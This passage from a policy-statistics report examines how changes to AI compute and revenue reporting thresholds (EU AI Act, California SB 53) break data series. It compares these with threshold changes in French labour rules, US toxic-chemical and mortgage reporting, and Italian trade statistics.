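With 16 reports, no statistical test could distinguish these two distributions, yet they differ by a factor of eight in the number of models above 10^23 FLOP. If model sizes follow a power law with a constant slope, the average reported model stays the same distance above the threshold however fast all models grow. The reported sizes then contain no information about growth, but an analyst who assumed a normal curve would still get a growth estimate from truncated regression.

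The standard correction for selection through a related variable, such as revenue, is the selection model that the economist James Heckman developed in the 1970s. The analyst first uses data on reporting and non-reporting firms to estimate each firm's probability of reporting, and calculates the firm's value of L from that probability. The analyst then regresses compute on its usual explanatory variables and L, which accounts for the part of the average that is due to selection.

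Heckman's method requires data on the revenue and other characteristics of firms that do not report, but many AI laboratories are private companies that publish little. It also works much better with a variable that affects whether a firm reports but not how much compute it uses. Revenue from an unrelated business might qualify, because it counts toward California's $500 million threshold. But a laboratory with a rich parent company can usually afford more chips, so this variable is doubtful too. The basic version of the method also assumes normal distributions, and the dozen developers known to have trained a model above 10^25 FLOP are too few for reliable estimates.

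### Clustering just below a threshold

All these calculations assume that a threshold does not affect what developers do. But a developer planning a run slightly above it could shrink the run slightly to avoid the duties, or count its compute in a more favorable way. Either response would leave too many reported sizes just below the threshold and too few just above it.

French labor law provides a well-measured case. A firm with 50 or more employees must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, share profits with its staff and send the authorities monthly details of its labor contracts. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used tax records covering all French firms from 1995 to 2007. Among manufacturers, they found a bulge in the number of firms just below 50 employees and a sharp drop at 50. Firms also tended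 to stay at 49: about 12% had exactly 49 employees two years running, compared with 4% at 47. They estimate that the duties cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labor.

*Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation* (Gourio and Roys, 2012) also describes many firms with exactly 49 employees. It models the rules as a one-time cost when a firm first reaches 50 employees, plus a continuing payroll tax.

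Both explanations assume that firms really stay small, but *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022) found that many only report that they do. Firms state their own headcount on tax returns, where a wrong figure carries no tax penalty. Errors in payroll records, by contrast, can bring heavy fines. When the researchers recalculated headcounts from payroll records using the tax form's definition, the spike at 49 disappeared. The share of firms that declared fewer employees than their payroll showed rose from about 50% to 70% at the threshold. Firms with 50 employees were especially likely to leave out one, and firms with 51 to leave out two, so that both reported 49.

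The two accounts are not fully reconciled. Garicano and colleagues still see a less clear drop at 50 in payroll data, and their cost estimate relies mainly on a shortage of firms at all sizes above the threshold. But Askenazy and colleagues have stronger evidence on the spike itself, because they compare two records of the same quantity for the same firms. France's statistical office, Insee, judged the declared headcounts too poor for statistical use and has corrected them in its data since 2008.

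A second source can recover firms' true size if they only misreport it to stay below a threshold. But if the threshold leads firms to actually stay smaller, it changes the growth being measured, and even better records won't show how large they would otherwise have been.

For training compute, hardware records from cloud companies could serve in place of payroll data. However, the jurisdictions compared in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rely on developers' own reports, and none has a technical way to detect developers that avoid a threshold by spreading training across reporting boundaries. The EU allows a 30% margin of error, so some underreporting would not break the rules.

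Clustering would also make it harder to compare the same size range before and after a threshold moves. In the second year of the invented example, about 1.4 models fall between 10^26 and 1.26 × 10^26 FLOP. If the regulator raised the threshold to 10^26 and the developers of these models cut their runs to stay below it, 6.7 models would exceed that level instead of 8.1. Measured growth in this count would be 2.9-fold instead of 3.5-fold, even if the analyst used the 10^26 cut-off in both years. The largest run would change only if it was close to the threshold.

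According to Brookings, some observers worry that California's AI law creates a "regulatory cliff" that could lead companies to stay just below 10^26 FLOP or organize their business to avoid the $500 million revenue threshold. Kumar and Manning note that regulation may deter developers from releasing models above a threshold. No published study appears to have measured either effect.

Such a study would be difficult with public data. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP has few precise estimates and ends before the EU's duties began, so at most it could show developers preparing for them. Garicano and colleagues show that random errors, typically of a factor of 1.65, would make the French pattern almost impossible to see on a chart. Estimates from benchmark scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which would spread a cluster at 9 × 10^24 FLOP from about 4 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^25.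 The documentation that EU providers must keep could be precise enough for a test, but the AI Office would have to request it for models just below 10^25 FLOP as well as those above.

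## What a series break is and which threshold changes would cause one

Whether a series has a break depends on the rules behind its figures, so a chart alone is not enough to identify one. The OECD's *Data and Metadata Presentation and Reporting Handbook* (2005), a draft manual for statistical agencies, treats a time series as continuous only if its compilers applied the same definitions, classifications and processes to every observation. In theory, any inconsistency is a series break, but agencies adjust their questionnaires and registers all the time, and many of these changes have no appreciable effect on continuity.

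The rule change is therefore separate from the discontinuity, which is the size of the resulting jump. If California had raised its revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million after SB 53 took effect, the definition of a large frontier developer would have changed, but the number of developers meeting it might not have.

Many breaks result from changes the statistical agency makes, such as a new sample or classification. For figures drawn from administrative records, the OECD also lists causes the agency may not control, including changes in laws or administrative procedures and mergers between businesses. AI developers' reports are administrative records, so a legislature can break the series by changing the law, without input from statisticians.

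### Breaks, real shifts, revisions and late reports

A real shift occurs when the data change because AI development has changed, while the reporting rule stays the same. In the invented example of 100 models a year, the number above the unchanged threshold of 10^25 FLOP rises from 15.9 to 34.5. That increase is real, even though developers still train 100 models a year.

A revision is any change to a figure that an agency has already released. Suppose a provider notifies the European Commission of a model at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and later corrects this to 9 × 10^24, which is below the 10^25 threshold. The count for the earlier year falls by one and becomes more accurate. With a series break, each year's figure can be correct under that year's rule, but the figures are not comparable across years. If an agency recalculates the earlier years under the new rule, it removes the break by revising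 the earlier figures.

Late reports make the newest figures too low. In credit statistics, the OECD notes, a first figure may cover only the largest financial institutions until the slower ones report. Large AI developers could also report first, because they have more compliance staff. The first count for a year would then be too low and the average model size too high.

Unlike a gap caused by late reports, a gap caused by a higher threshold does not close with time. An analyst can tell the two apart by saving every published version of a figure, as a 2004 workshop of the OECD and the UK's statistical office recommended. If the count for 2027 is 12 in January 2028, 15 in April and still 15 in July, late reports probably no longer explain why the count is lower than in 2026.

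The EU's transition period for older models, which ends in August 2027, makes some records late and leaves others out. Dating each model by its release would put the late records in the right years, but models that providers withdrew before the deadline would still be missing.

### Hard cases

A threshold can lose its original meaning even if the rule doesn't change. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run took about 5 × 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2023 and 5 × 10^26 by mid-2026. A model just above the EU's threshold therefore went from using about a fifth of the largest run's compute to using a fiftieth. Erben and colleagues point out that newer models at the same threshold are also more capable, because better algorithms get more out of the same compute.

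A series labeled "models above 10^25 FLOP" has no break under the OECD's definition. If the same series is labeled "frontier models", its meaning has drifted, but there is no date at which to mark a break. The OECD accepts that a clean break can be better than keeping a classification that no longer fits reality. With a frontier-relative threshold, the label stays accurate but the cut-off in FLOP keeps changing.

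A new interpretation of "cumulative" compute would be a series break even if the text of the AI Act, including the 10^25 FLOP threshold, stayed the same. Suppose private synthetic data account for a fifth of every model's training compute, and the Commission stops counting them. A model would then need 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP by the old measure to cross the threshold. The count for the second year of the invented example would fall from 34.5 to 31.0, or by 10%.

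Erben and colleagues expect new training methods to keep blurring the term, so regulators may have to reassess it often. Until they do, some providers might count a new method while others leave it out, and the series would gradually become inconsistent as notifications came in. The Commission could fix either problem only if providers had listed the compute for each training phase separately.

A new law that adds reporting companies breaks any series that combines jurisdictions. New York and Illinois start publishing lists of large frontier developers in 2027, while California has no such list. A researcher who counts "developers registered with a US state" might find none in 2026 and five in 2027, although the same five companies existed in both years. California's own figures would be unaffected. If a sixth company then trains its first model above 10^26 FLOP and meets the revenue threshold,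 the increase from five to six reflects a real change in the number of large developers.

Stricter enforcement can have a similar effect. The Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models in August 2026. If some providers had ignored the duty to notify until then, notifications would rise afterwards even though the threshold and the models it covered had not changed.

### Separating growth from the effect of a rule change

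When a threshold moves, an analyst can split the change in the reported figure into two parts:

change in the reported figure = change at constant scope + effect of the scope change

The change at constant scope compares both years under one threshold. The remainder is due to the new rule. In the invented example, the regulator receives 15.9 reports in the first year, raises the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, and receives 8.1 in the second. The reported figure falls by 7.8, and there are two ways to split this:

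| | Old scope (above 10^25 FLOP) | New scope (above 10^26 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 15.9 | 2.3 |
| Year 2 | 34.5 | 8.1 |
| Change at constant scope | +18.6 | +5.8 |
| Effect of the scope change | 8.1 − 34.5 = −26.4 | 2.3 − 15.9 = −13.6 |
| Change in the reported figure | −7.8 | −7.8 |

The two splits differ because the number of models between the thresholds grew from 13.6 to 26.4. At the old scope, those 12.8 additional models count as growth, and the rule change then removes all 26.4 models in the range. At the new scope, the comparison excludes the range, so its growth appears in neither term. Both splits are correct, but they describe different groups of models. Averaging them gives +12.2 and −20.0, which sum to the same total but describe neither group.

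The choice of threshold also affects how large the growth looks. The count rises by more models under the old scope (18.6 against 5.8) but by a larger multiple under the new one (3.5-fold against 2.2-fold). A regulator that publishes only one of these figures should state which threshold it used.

In practice, the available data usually determine which threshold the regulator can use to compare the two years. After the threshold rises, nobody reports the models below it, so the regulator never learns that 34.5 models exceeded the old threshold in the second year. It can still find the 2.3 models above the new threshold in its first-year records if those records state each model's compute. If the regulator had instead lowered the threshold to 10^24 FLOP, it would have received 72.6 reports in the second year, 56.7 more than in the first. It could calculate that 18.6 of the increase came from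 models above the old threshold and 38.1 from the rule change. It could not measure growth in the number of models above 10^24 FLOP, because it would have no first-year data on the smaller models. Whichever way the threshold moves, the regulator can compare the two years only above the higher threshold.

The OECD asks agencies to announce a break well in advance, explain its cause and, where possible, publish the size of its effect. The break should be visible in every table, and a line graph should not join the points on either side of it.

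### Changes and near-changes to AI thresholds

Most of the changes so far either came before any reporting began or ended a rule before it produced public figures. The table shows how these changes affected coverage and how two changes that lawmakers could still make would affect it.

| Change | Coverage | Can analysts recompute earlier figures? |
|---|---|---|
| Revocation of the 2023 US executive order (January 2025) | Down to zero | No, because no public series exists |
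| Withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Framework (May 2025) | No change, because its controls never took effect | There are none |
| Higher revenue threshold in SB 53 (2025, before passage) | Down for the heavier duties | There are none |
| Higher threshold for general-purpose models in the EU guidelines (2025, before the duties began) | Down | There are none |
| Federal preemption of state duties (possible) | Down, perhaps to zero | Only from saved copies of public documents |
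| Increase of the EU's 10^25 threshold (under discussion) | Down | Yes, above the new threshold |

#### Federal rules in the United States

President Biden's October 2023 executive order introduced the threshold of 10^26 operations into US policy by requiring developers to tell the Commerce Department about training runs above it. EA Crux Project's *Compute Thresholds* lists a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule requiring companies to report quarterly on large training runs, including those planned for the next six months. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and the department never adopted the rule.

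Epoch AI estimates that the first model above 10^26 FLOP was Grok-3, which xAI released about four weeks after the revocation. An annual count of released models above the threshold would therefore have been zero for 2023 and 2024, and would have ended just before the first one appeared. Reports on planned training runs could have shown the increase earlier. But the same run could have appeared in several quarterly reports, first as planned and later as carried out, so adding up the quarters would have counted it more than once.

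California's reports, which began in January 2026, use the same 10^26 threshold but do not continue this series, because they cover only models designed for general use. A specialized biological model is outside the law, whatever its size.

The AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule the Commerce Department issued in January 2025, would have required licenses to export advanced chips and the parameters of some models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It exempted models whose parameters were openly available and closed models less powerful than the best open one. The release of a more powerful open model could therefore have narrowed the rule's scope without any amendment. The department announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the framework, days before companies had to comply. Even if the rule had taken effect, license applications would have been a poor measure of training, because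 a developer that kept its model in the United States would not have needed a license.

Congress could also end the state series by overriding state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, but such an order cannot repeal them. All three main federal proposals of December 2026 would leave stronger state laws in place.

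If a later law did override the states, researchers could keep copies of the transparency reports and lists of registered firms, which are public, but the confidential quarterly summaries would end and leave no public record. A federal regulator could start its own series, but if the state duties ended on the day the federal ones began, no period would have data under both sets of rules.

#### The drafting of California's SB 53

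In July 2025, the bill that became California's law covered anyone who had trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. A committee then added a revenue threshold of $100 million to spare small start-ups, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). By September the threshold was $500 million, according to a later analysis by the Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

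Raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million narrowed the group with full duties, but the same round of amendments gave developers below the threshold lighter duties. A frontier developer with $300 million in revenue went from full duties to a short transparency report and incident reporting. One with $50 million, which the $100 million threshold would have exempted entirely, now had to publish the short report too. The number of developers with some duty could therefore rise even though the threshold had gone up.

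The amendments also changed which models need a transparency report. The July version would have required large developers to publish one for every new foundation model, whatever the model's size. The September version, now law, requires one only for models above 10^26 operations. A company that releases one model above the threshold and five below it would have published six reports under the July version but publishes one under the law. If California returned to the broader rule, the number of reports could jump, and the state would have no earlier reports on the smaller models for comparison.

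Incident counts could break in the same way. The July text treated any unauthorized access to a model's parameters as a critical safety incident, while the September text includes it only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. A return to the July wording would add thefts to the counts that developers did not previously have to report.

The most important change for future data is in who can move the threshold. The July text would have let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. The definition was supposed to follow well-resourced developers at the frontier, and the Attorney General could not have added smaller developers, or those well behind the frontier, without new legislation. These redefinitions could have caused a series break every year, and most of the breaks would probably have reduced coverage.

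The legislature removed that power. The Department of Technology's yearly reviews, the first due by January 1, 2027, produce only recommendations. Each break therefore requires a new law, which makes breaks rarer and easier to date but drift more likely. Orrick warns that the thresholds may not keep pace with training methods.

#### The EU guidelines

According to Orrick, the Commission raised the threshold for general-purpose models tenfold and weakened its legal effect between the consultation draft and the final guidelines of July 18, 2025. In the draft, a model that crossed the threshold and could generate text or images was presumed to be general-purpose, though the provider could rebut this. In the final text, meeting these criteria is only an indication that a model is general-purpose. Both changes reduce coverage, but the second makes the reduction hard to measure because it leaves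 more to judgment.

Another revision changed what counts as a separate model. Under the draft, a provider could have created a new model by modifying its own, but the final guidelines rule this out. Suppose a provider releases a base model and four modified versions, each with enough additional training to count as new under the draft. The total would have been five models under the draft but is one under the final guidelines.

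The final guidelines also make explicit that the duty to notify can arise before training ends. For a training run from November 2026 to February 2027, the notification could fall in 2026, but under a rule based on completed training it would fall in 2027. Switching from one rule to the other would move models between years without changing the total over a longer period. Erben and colleagues suggest a first notification when the developer commits its computing resources, a fuller one after training, and another once the model is final. The Commission could then count models consistently by any of the three dates.

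None of these revisions broke a series, because the guidelines appeared two weeks before the duties began. But the European Commission's guidelines include a section on their own review and update, so any of these choices could change again. The unit of counting would be the hardest to reverse. To count modified versions separately, the Commission would need to know which earlier models had such versions and how much compute each version took, which a single notification per model may not include.

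### The dispute over the EU's 10^25 threshold

The Commission can change the 10^25 FLOP threshold through a delegated act, which is secondary legislation that amends details of a law. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, an article for the news service MLex, that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own firms. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision and a mechanism for rebutting the classification. Among European companies, Mistral, the only EU developer on Epoch AI's list, would have received most of the immediate relief, though others might have been planning larger models.

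Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. They argue that the lower threshold captures too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and that the AI Office can evaluate only a limited number thoroughly. They think a compute threshold works best if it picks out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The European Commission has acknowledged that the expert project behind the study informed its guidelines, but the recommendation is not the Commission's official position.

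Judging by public data, 10^26 would have been too high for the study's aim, since at most seven models have public estimates above it. A somewhat lower threshold would have fit that aim better, unless several more models exceed 10^26 but lack public estimates because of secrecy.

There are also arguments for lowering or replacing the threshold. Because compute is becoming a weaker guide to capability, LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) raises the possibility of qualitative criteria or rules for developers instead of models. Erben and colleagues would lower the threshold only as a last resort, because many outdated models would then fall under the law. They suggest that regulators might need to exclude models by development date. That exclusion would change the scope of the statistics a second time and remove the older models needed for comparison over time.

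The Commission planned to brief member states in September 2025 and preferred to keep the question separate from its wider simplification of digital rules. An internal note from early 2026 included a review of the compute threshold among that year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and governments had urged one and tens of models were about to cross the threshold. Bertuzzi described the issue as a conflict between keeping up with technology and giving companies legal certainty.

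The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, but for other reasons. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) links the amendment to missing technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The amendment gave companies more time to meet the rules for high-risk AI systems but did not pause the duties for general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

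Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, defended the Act's ability to keep up with new developments. The Commission was then reviewing answers from more than 30 companies about their safety and security measures. A request for information does not establish that a company has a model above 10^25 FLOP, so this number is not a count of developers above that threshold. By early December the Commission did not appear to have published a delegated act changing the threshold.

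If the threshold rises to 10^26 FLOP, earlier counts can be recalculated at the new level because notifications include each model's estimated compute. The AI Office could continue part of the old series by requesting technical documentation for models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. But it would first have to know that each model exists, and open-source models would become exempt from the documentation duty.

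The frequency of threshold changes also matters. Erben and colleagues propose reviews twice a year and note that each new level would have to allow for a doubling of training compute over the next six months. With two changes a year, every annual count would combine several thresholds. The OECD suggests spacing major changes of concept four to six years apart so that users can rely on a series. But at fivefold growth a year, the largest training runs would become 625 times as large in four years, and a threshold left unchanged for that long would fall far behind the frontier it is supposed to stay close to. Separate thresholds for safety duties and for notifications would satisfy both aims, but they would probably require an amendment to the Act.

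## How other compulsory reporting schemes have handled threshold changes

Governments have changed the size thresholds of several older reporting schemes, and the effects are visible in the published data. US regulators lowered the thresholds for reporting toxic chemicals in 2000 and 2001. They raised the reporting threshold for mortgage lenders in 2020, but a court struck down the change in 2022. Italy raised its threshold for reporting imports from other EU countries in January 2026. Italy's statisticians came closest to keeping their data comparable over time, because they could estimate the exempted firms' imports from tax records.

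### Toxic chemicals in the United States

The Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) is the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA)'s public register of the chemicals that industrial facilities release or manage as waste. It has data from 1987 onward and covers more than 800 chemicals, according to EPA's *Current TRI Chemical Information*. A facility has to report a chemical only if it makes, processes or uses more than a threshold amount in a year. For most chemicals the threshold is 10,000 or 25,000 pounds, depending on the activity.

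EPA's *Lead and Lead Compounds Lowering Reporting Thresholds* explains that these thresholds are too high for chemicals that stay in the environment for a long time and build up in living organisms. In October 1999 EPA lowered them for a group of such chemicals. The change applied from reporting year 2000, according to NCASI's *Final Rule Lowering Reporting Thresholds for Persistent Bioaccumulative Toxic Chemicals* (1999), an industry notice. EPA (2001) then cut the threshold for lead and lead compounds to 100 pounds, starting with data for 2001. It left open a further cut to 10 pounds, according to Environmental Defense, a campaign group.

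The new lead threshold was 100 to 250 times lower than the old ones, so facilities could enter the data without changing anything they did. A factory that used 5,000 pounds of lead a year and released 200 pounds of it would have first appeared in the data for 2001, raising reported national releases by 200 pounds. The old thresholds still apply to lead in stainless steel, brass and bronze, so the figures for lead have combined two reporting rules since 2001.

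EPA's remedy is a set of fixed lists of "core chemicals", which its *TRI Supplemental Documentation* provides for eight starting years between 1988 and 2012. Each list contains only chemicals whose reporting requirements have stayed the same since that year. By this definition, lead belongs on the 2001 list but not on the 1988 list. Adding up releases of the chemicals on the 1988 list gives a consistent total since that year, but it leaves out the chemicals that concerned EPA enough to change their reporting rules. The lists also do not keep the set of reporting industries constant, so users have to do that separately.

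It would be better to keep lead in the long series and count only the facilities above the old threshold. However, the threshold depends on how much lead a facility makes, processes or uses, while the reports mainly cover releases and waste, so they may not show which facilities to count. California's transparency reports for AI models can similarly omit training compute, which determines whether a model is covered.

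EPA has kept the new rules stable. Lead, mercury and dioxins still had special low thresholds in 2025, including a tenth of a gram for dioxins (EPA, 2025). A series on lead that starts in 2001 therefore has more than two decades of comparable data.

### Mortgage lending in the United States

The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA) requires lenders to report the mortgage applications they receive and the loans they make. Regulators use the data to look for discrimination and to see whether lenders serve their communities. From 2018, a lender had to report its closed-end mortgages, which are loans of a fixed amount, if it had made at least 25 of them in each of the two preceding years. In April 2020 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) raised this threshold to 100 loans, effective July 1. CFPB's *Home Mortgage Disclosure (Regulation C)* (2020) estimated the effect from 2018 data:

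| | Threshold of 25 loans | Threshold of 100 loans | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenders required to report | 4,860 | 3,160 | −35% |
| Closed-end loans they made | 6.323 million | 6.211 million | −1.8% |
| Share of all US closed-end loans | 87.8% | 86.3% | −1.5 points |

The rule exempted more than a third of the lenders but less than 2% of the loans, because the exempted lenders were so small. They made about 66 loans each in 2018, compared with almost 2,000 for each lender that still had to report. The share of loans lost rises quickly at higher thresholds. The CFPB rejected a threshold of 500 loans, which would have exempted 82% of reporting banks and credit unions and 19% of their loans.

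The small national loss was also uneven. The CFPB expected to lose about 13% of the records on loans for apartment buildings. It estimated that about 1,200 of 74,600 census tracts (small areas used for population statistics) would lose at least a fifth of their data, including about 5% of rural tracts. The CFPB's *HMDA Threshold Report Blog* (2021) found that lenders with fewer than 100 loans made a larger share of their loans in rural areas, in low-to-moderate income areas and to property investors. Removing these lenders therefore changes the mix of reported loans as well as the number.

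#### What happened to the published figures

The number of reporting institutions fell by 18.8% in 2020. NCUA's *FFIEC Announces Availability of 2020 Data on Mortgage Lending*, the official release, names the new threshold as one reason. Over the same period, falling numbers of lenders coincided with a boom in lending. Liu, Jo and colleagues (2021), in *Data Point*, CFPB's yearly overview, report that closed-end loans rose by 65%, mainly because homeowners refinanced. The reverse happened in 2023, when the lower threshold returned. CSBS's *FFIEC Publishes 2023 Data on Mortgage Lending* (2024) gives the figures for that change:

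| Data year | Threshold | Reporting institutions | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 25 loans | 5,508 | 15.1 million |
| 2020 | 100 loans | 4,475 | 22.7 million |
| 2022 | 100 loans | 4,460 | 14.3 million |
| 2023 | 25 loans | 5,113 | 10 million |

Anyone who used the number of lenders to judge the state of the mortgage market would have got the direction wrong both times.

The number of reporting institutions would have fallen further in 2020 if every exempted lender had stopped reporting. The rule took effect mid-year, after lenders had collected six months of data, and CFPB let them submit the full year voluntarily. Liu and colleagues identified 1,684 newly exempted lenders, of which 893 still reported. The other 791 could account for about three quarters of the net fall of 1,033 institutions. They made about 73,000 loans in 2019, less than 1% of the total.

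The lenders that voluntarily kept reporting would be a poor guide to those that stopped. All 1,684 lenders made about 116,000 loans in 2019, of which the 893 that kept reporting made an estimated 43,000. In 2020 those 893 made 116,000, almost three times as many. One possible explanation is that fast-growing lenders kept their reporting systems running because they expected to cross the new threshold soon. If the 791 lenders that stopped reporting grew at the same pace as the whole market, they made about 120,000 loans in 2020. Applying the voluntary reporters' growth rate to them would give an estimate of almost 200,000.

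Liu and colleagues disclosed the new threshold at the start of their overview, measured how many loans the exempted lenders had made, and judged that the change probably had little effect on overall trends. That conclusion is fair for national loan totals but does not extend to the number of lenders or to rural areas. They began their comparisons in 2018 because a larger redesign that year had made earlier data less comparable. The CFPB publishes records of individual applications, so researchers can apply the 100-loan threshold to earlier years.

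#### The return to 25 loans

On September 23, 2022, a federal court in Washington, D.C., struck down the higher threshold of 100 loans (CFPB, *Home Mortgage Disclosure (Regulation C); Judicial Vacatur of Coverage Threshold*). The court called CFPB's justification "arbitrary and capricious", according to Compliance Cohort's *CFPB Breaks Silence on HMDA Closed-End Loan Reporting Threshold*. CFPB applied the 25-loan threshold from the 2023 data onward and said it would not pursue lenders with 25 to 99 loans for failing to report data from 2020 to 2022, according to the credit union association NAFCU (*CFPB Responds to Federal Court Vacating HMDA Closed-End Mortgage Threshold*). The data therefore have a three-year gap for many small lenders.

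The number of reporting institutions rose by 653 in 2023, but this is a poor measure of the threshold change's effect because it is the net result of everything that happened to lenders that year. Some of the lenders that came back under the rule may already have been reporting voluntarily, and others may have merged, closed or made too few loans. Consumer Finance Monitor's *FFIEC announces release of 2023 HMDA data snapshot* (2024), a law firm's blog post, nevertheless suggests that such a modest increase calls the lower threshold into question.

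#### Shorter reports for small lenders

Since 2018, Congress has allowed most banks and credit unions that make fewer than 500 closed-end loans a year to leave out many of the details for each loan. About 1,630 of the 1,700 lenders that the CFPB expected to exempt in 2020 already qualified for these shorter reports. The CFPB estimated that a typical small lender in this group, with 50 records a year, would save a further $2,200 a year if it stopped reporting altogether. Its impact analysis puts the total savings from the higher threshold at $6.4 million a year, although another part of the same document gives $11.2 million.

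HMDA also exempts banks with assets below a threshold that the CFPB adjusts over time. The threshold was $10 million before 1997 and is $59 million for 2026, according to the CFPB. California's revenue threshold for AI developers, by contrast, is fixed.

### Trade between EU countries

The EU's Intrastat system collects data on trade in goods between member states directly from companies (Eurostat, *The Intrastat System*, 2007). Customs declarations cannot supply these data because goods move freely within the single market. Each country sets its own reporting thresholds, one for goods arriving and one for goods leaving.

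Countries have traditionally set trade-reporting thresholds to cover a required share of trade value. An agency can rank companies by the value of their trade, add them up from the largest downward until it reaches that share, and set the threshold at the trade of the last company added. EU rules currently require data on 95% of goods sent to other member states, according to Statistics Estonia. The EU abolished the equivalent minimum for imports in 2022 to encourage agencies to use existing records instead.

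Because trade is highly concentrated, this approach leaves out most companies but little trade. *Statistical burden reduction and new monthly estimates of intra-EU imports* (2026), from Italy's statistical office, Istat, reports that about 14,000 of Italy's 720,000 importers (2%) had to file in 2024, and that they accounted for 91% of import value.

Italy raised its reporting threshold for imports from €350,000 to €2 million a quarter, starting with the data for January 2026. About 10,000 of the 14,000 companies that had been filing no longer have to. The reports now cover about 80% of import value, and Istat, the national statistics office, estimates the rest.

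#### Estimating the missing imports

Istat receives two kinds of records on the exempted companies. The Italian tax authority provides monthly data from electronic invoices, which show how much each company bought from suppliers elsewhere in the EU but not which goods. Other member states provide export records, which identify the goods but omit exports by small suppliers.

For each exempted company, Istat combines the two:

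estimated imports of a product from a country = invoice total × share of that product and country in the export records + trade that appears only in the export records

Suppose an Italian company's invoices for one month total €300,000, and other countries' export records show €150,000 of German machinery and €50,000 of French plastics going to it. Istat would split the invoice total in the same proportions, 75% and 25%, to estimate €225,000 of German machinery and €75,000 of French plastics. If the export records also show €20,000 of goods that the company is only processing for a foreign owner, Istat adds them separately, because no sale took place and there is no invoice. The company's estimated imports are then €320,000.

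For companies that appear only in the invoice data, Istat uses the supplier's tax residence as the shipment's country of origin and assumes the typical mix of products for the company's industry.

Before it stopped collecting the reports, Istat compared its estimates with what the affected companies had declared. In each month from February to May 2025, the estimated total was between 0.03% and 0.38% below the declared total. These companies account for about 11% of import value, so the largest error would change Italy's total by only about 0.04%. The change of method is still a series break under the OECD's definition.

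The detailed estimates are less accurate. Istat measured how well the estimated mix of products from each country matched the declared one, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. In November 2025 the score was 0.97 for France, 0.77 for Germany and 0.46 for Czechia. For optical, medical and other precision instruments, it was 0.53. Istat published these scores with its explanation of the new method, so users can see which figures to treat with caution.

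Estonia has gone further. Statistics Estonia's *Main changes in Intrastat 2025* announced the end of its survey of arriving goods after three years of analysis showed that other countries' data were good enough. Both countries depend on their trading partners continuing to survey exports, because nobody would have detailed records to share if every member state dropped both surveys.

### How the three schemes compare

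| | Toxics Release Inventory | HMDA | Intrastat imports in Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold set by level or coverage? | Level, in pounds of each chemical | Level, in loans per year | Coverage until 2022; no required minimum since |
| Outside source for the missing part? | None in EPA's fixed lists | Partly: bank filings help estimate the total number of loans | Yes: invoices and partner countries' export records |
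| Comparable series for users? | Yes, without the chemicals whose rules changed | Nearly, for national loan totals; no, for numbers of lenders | Yes, for total imports; less so for some countries and products |

Setting a threshold by coverage does not by itself prevent a series break. Italy's coverage fell by 11 percentage points in 2026, far more than HMDA's 1.5, but Italy's total remained comparable because invoices supplied the missing data. HMDA's loan total changed little because the exempted lenders had so few loans.

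### What would work for AI

Raising a threshold affects totals less than counts, and this should hold for AI as well, because training compute is as concentrated as trade. In Kumar and Manning's data for 2023, only about a quarter of the models with known compute accounted for 90% of training compute. A regulator that raised its threshold to a tenth of the largest run would have excluded most of the models but only 10% of the compute. It could publish total training compute alongside the number of models if developers report their compute, as they must in the EU.

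A law could also set the threshold by coverage, for example at the level that captures 90% of all training compute. Such a threshold would rise as models grew, much like a frontier-relative one. If every model used four times as much compute, the threshold would quadruple and the number of reports would stay the same, so the number of reports would not reflect the growth. To calculate the 90%, the regulator would also need to know how much compute the unreported models used. Statistical agencies can use tax records to estimate trade below their reporting thresholds.

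#### Speed of growth

Thresholds for chemicals and mortgages can stay useful for decades, but AI changes too quickly for its thresholds to last that long. EPA cut the lead threshold by a factor of 100 for some facilities and 250 for others. At fivefold growth a year, the largest training runs grow by that much in about three years, and by a factor of four, the size of the HMDA change, in about ten months.

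HMDA's requirement that a lender exceed the threshold two years in a row would be a particularly bad fit for AI reporting. The rule keeps lenders from moving in and out of the data because of one unusual year, but an AI developer whose training runs grew fivefold a year could be using 25 times as much compute by the time it had to report.

#### Small numbers of developers

Istat's estimates cover so many exempted companies that errors in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose the estimate for each company is typically off by 40%, with no tendency to be too high or too low. The total would typically be off by 0.4% for 10,000 companies of equal size, but by about 12% for 12, the number of developers known to have trained a model above 10^25 FLOP. The error would be larger if one developer accounted for much of the compute.

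Having few reporting companies also makes it harder for the regulator to publish the data it collects. HMDA's national figures combine thousands of lenders, so a reader cannot work out any single lender's business from them. If a published total covered only two or three AI developers, each could subtract its own compute and learn a good deal about its competitors.

#### The missing outside source

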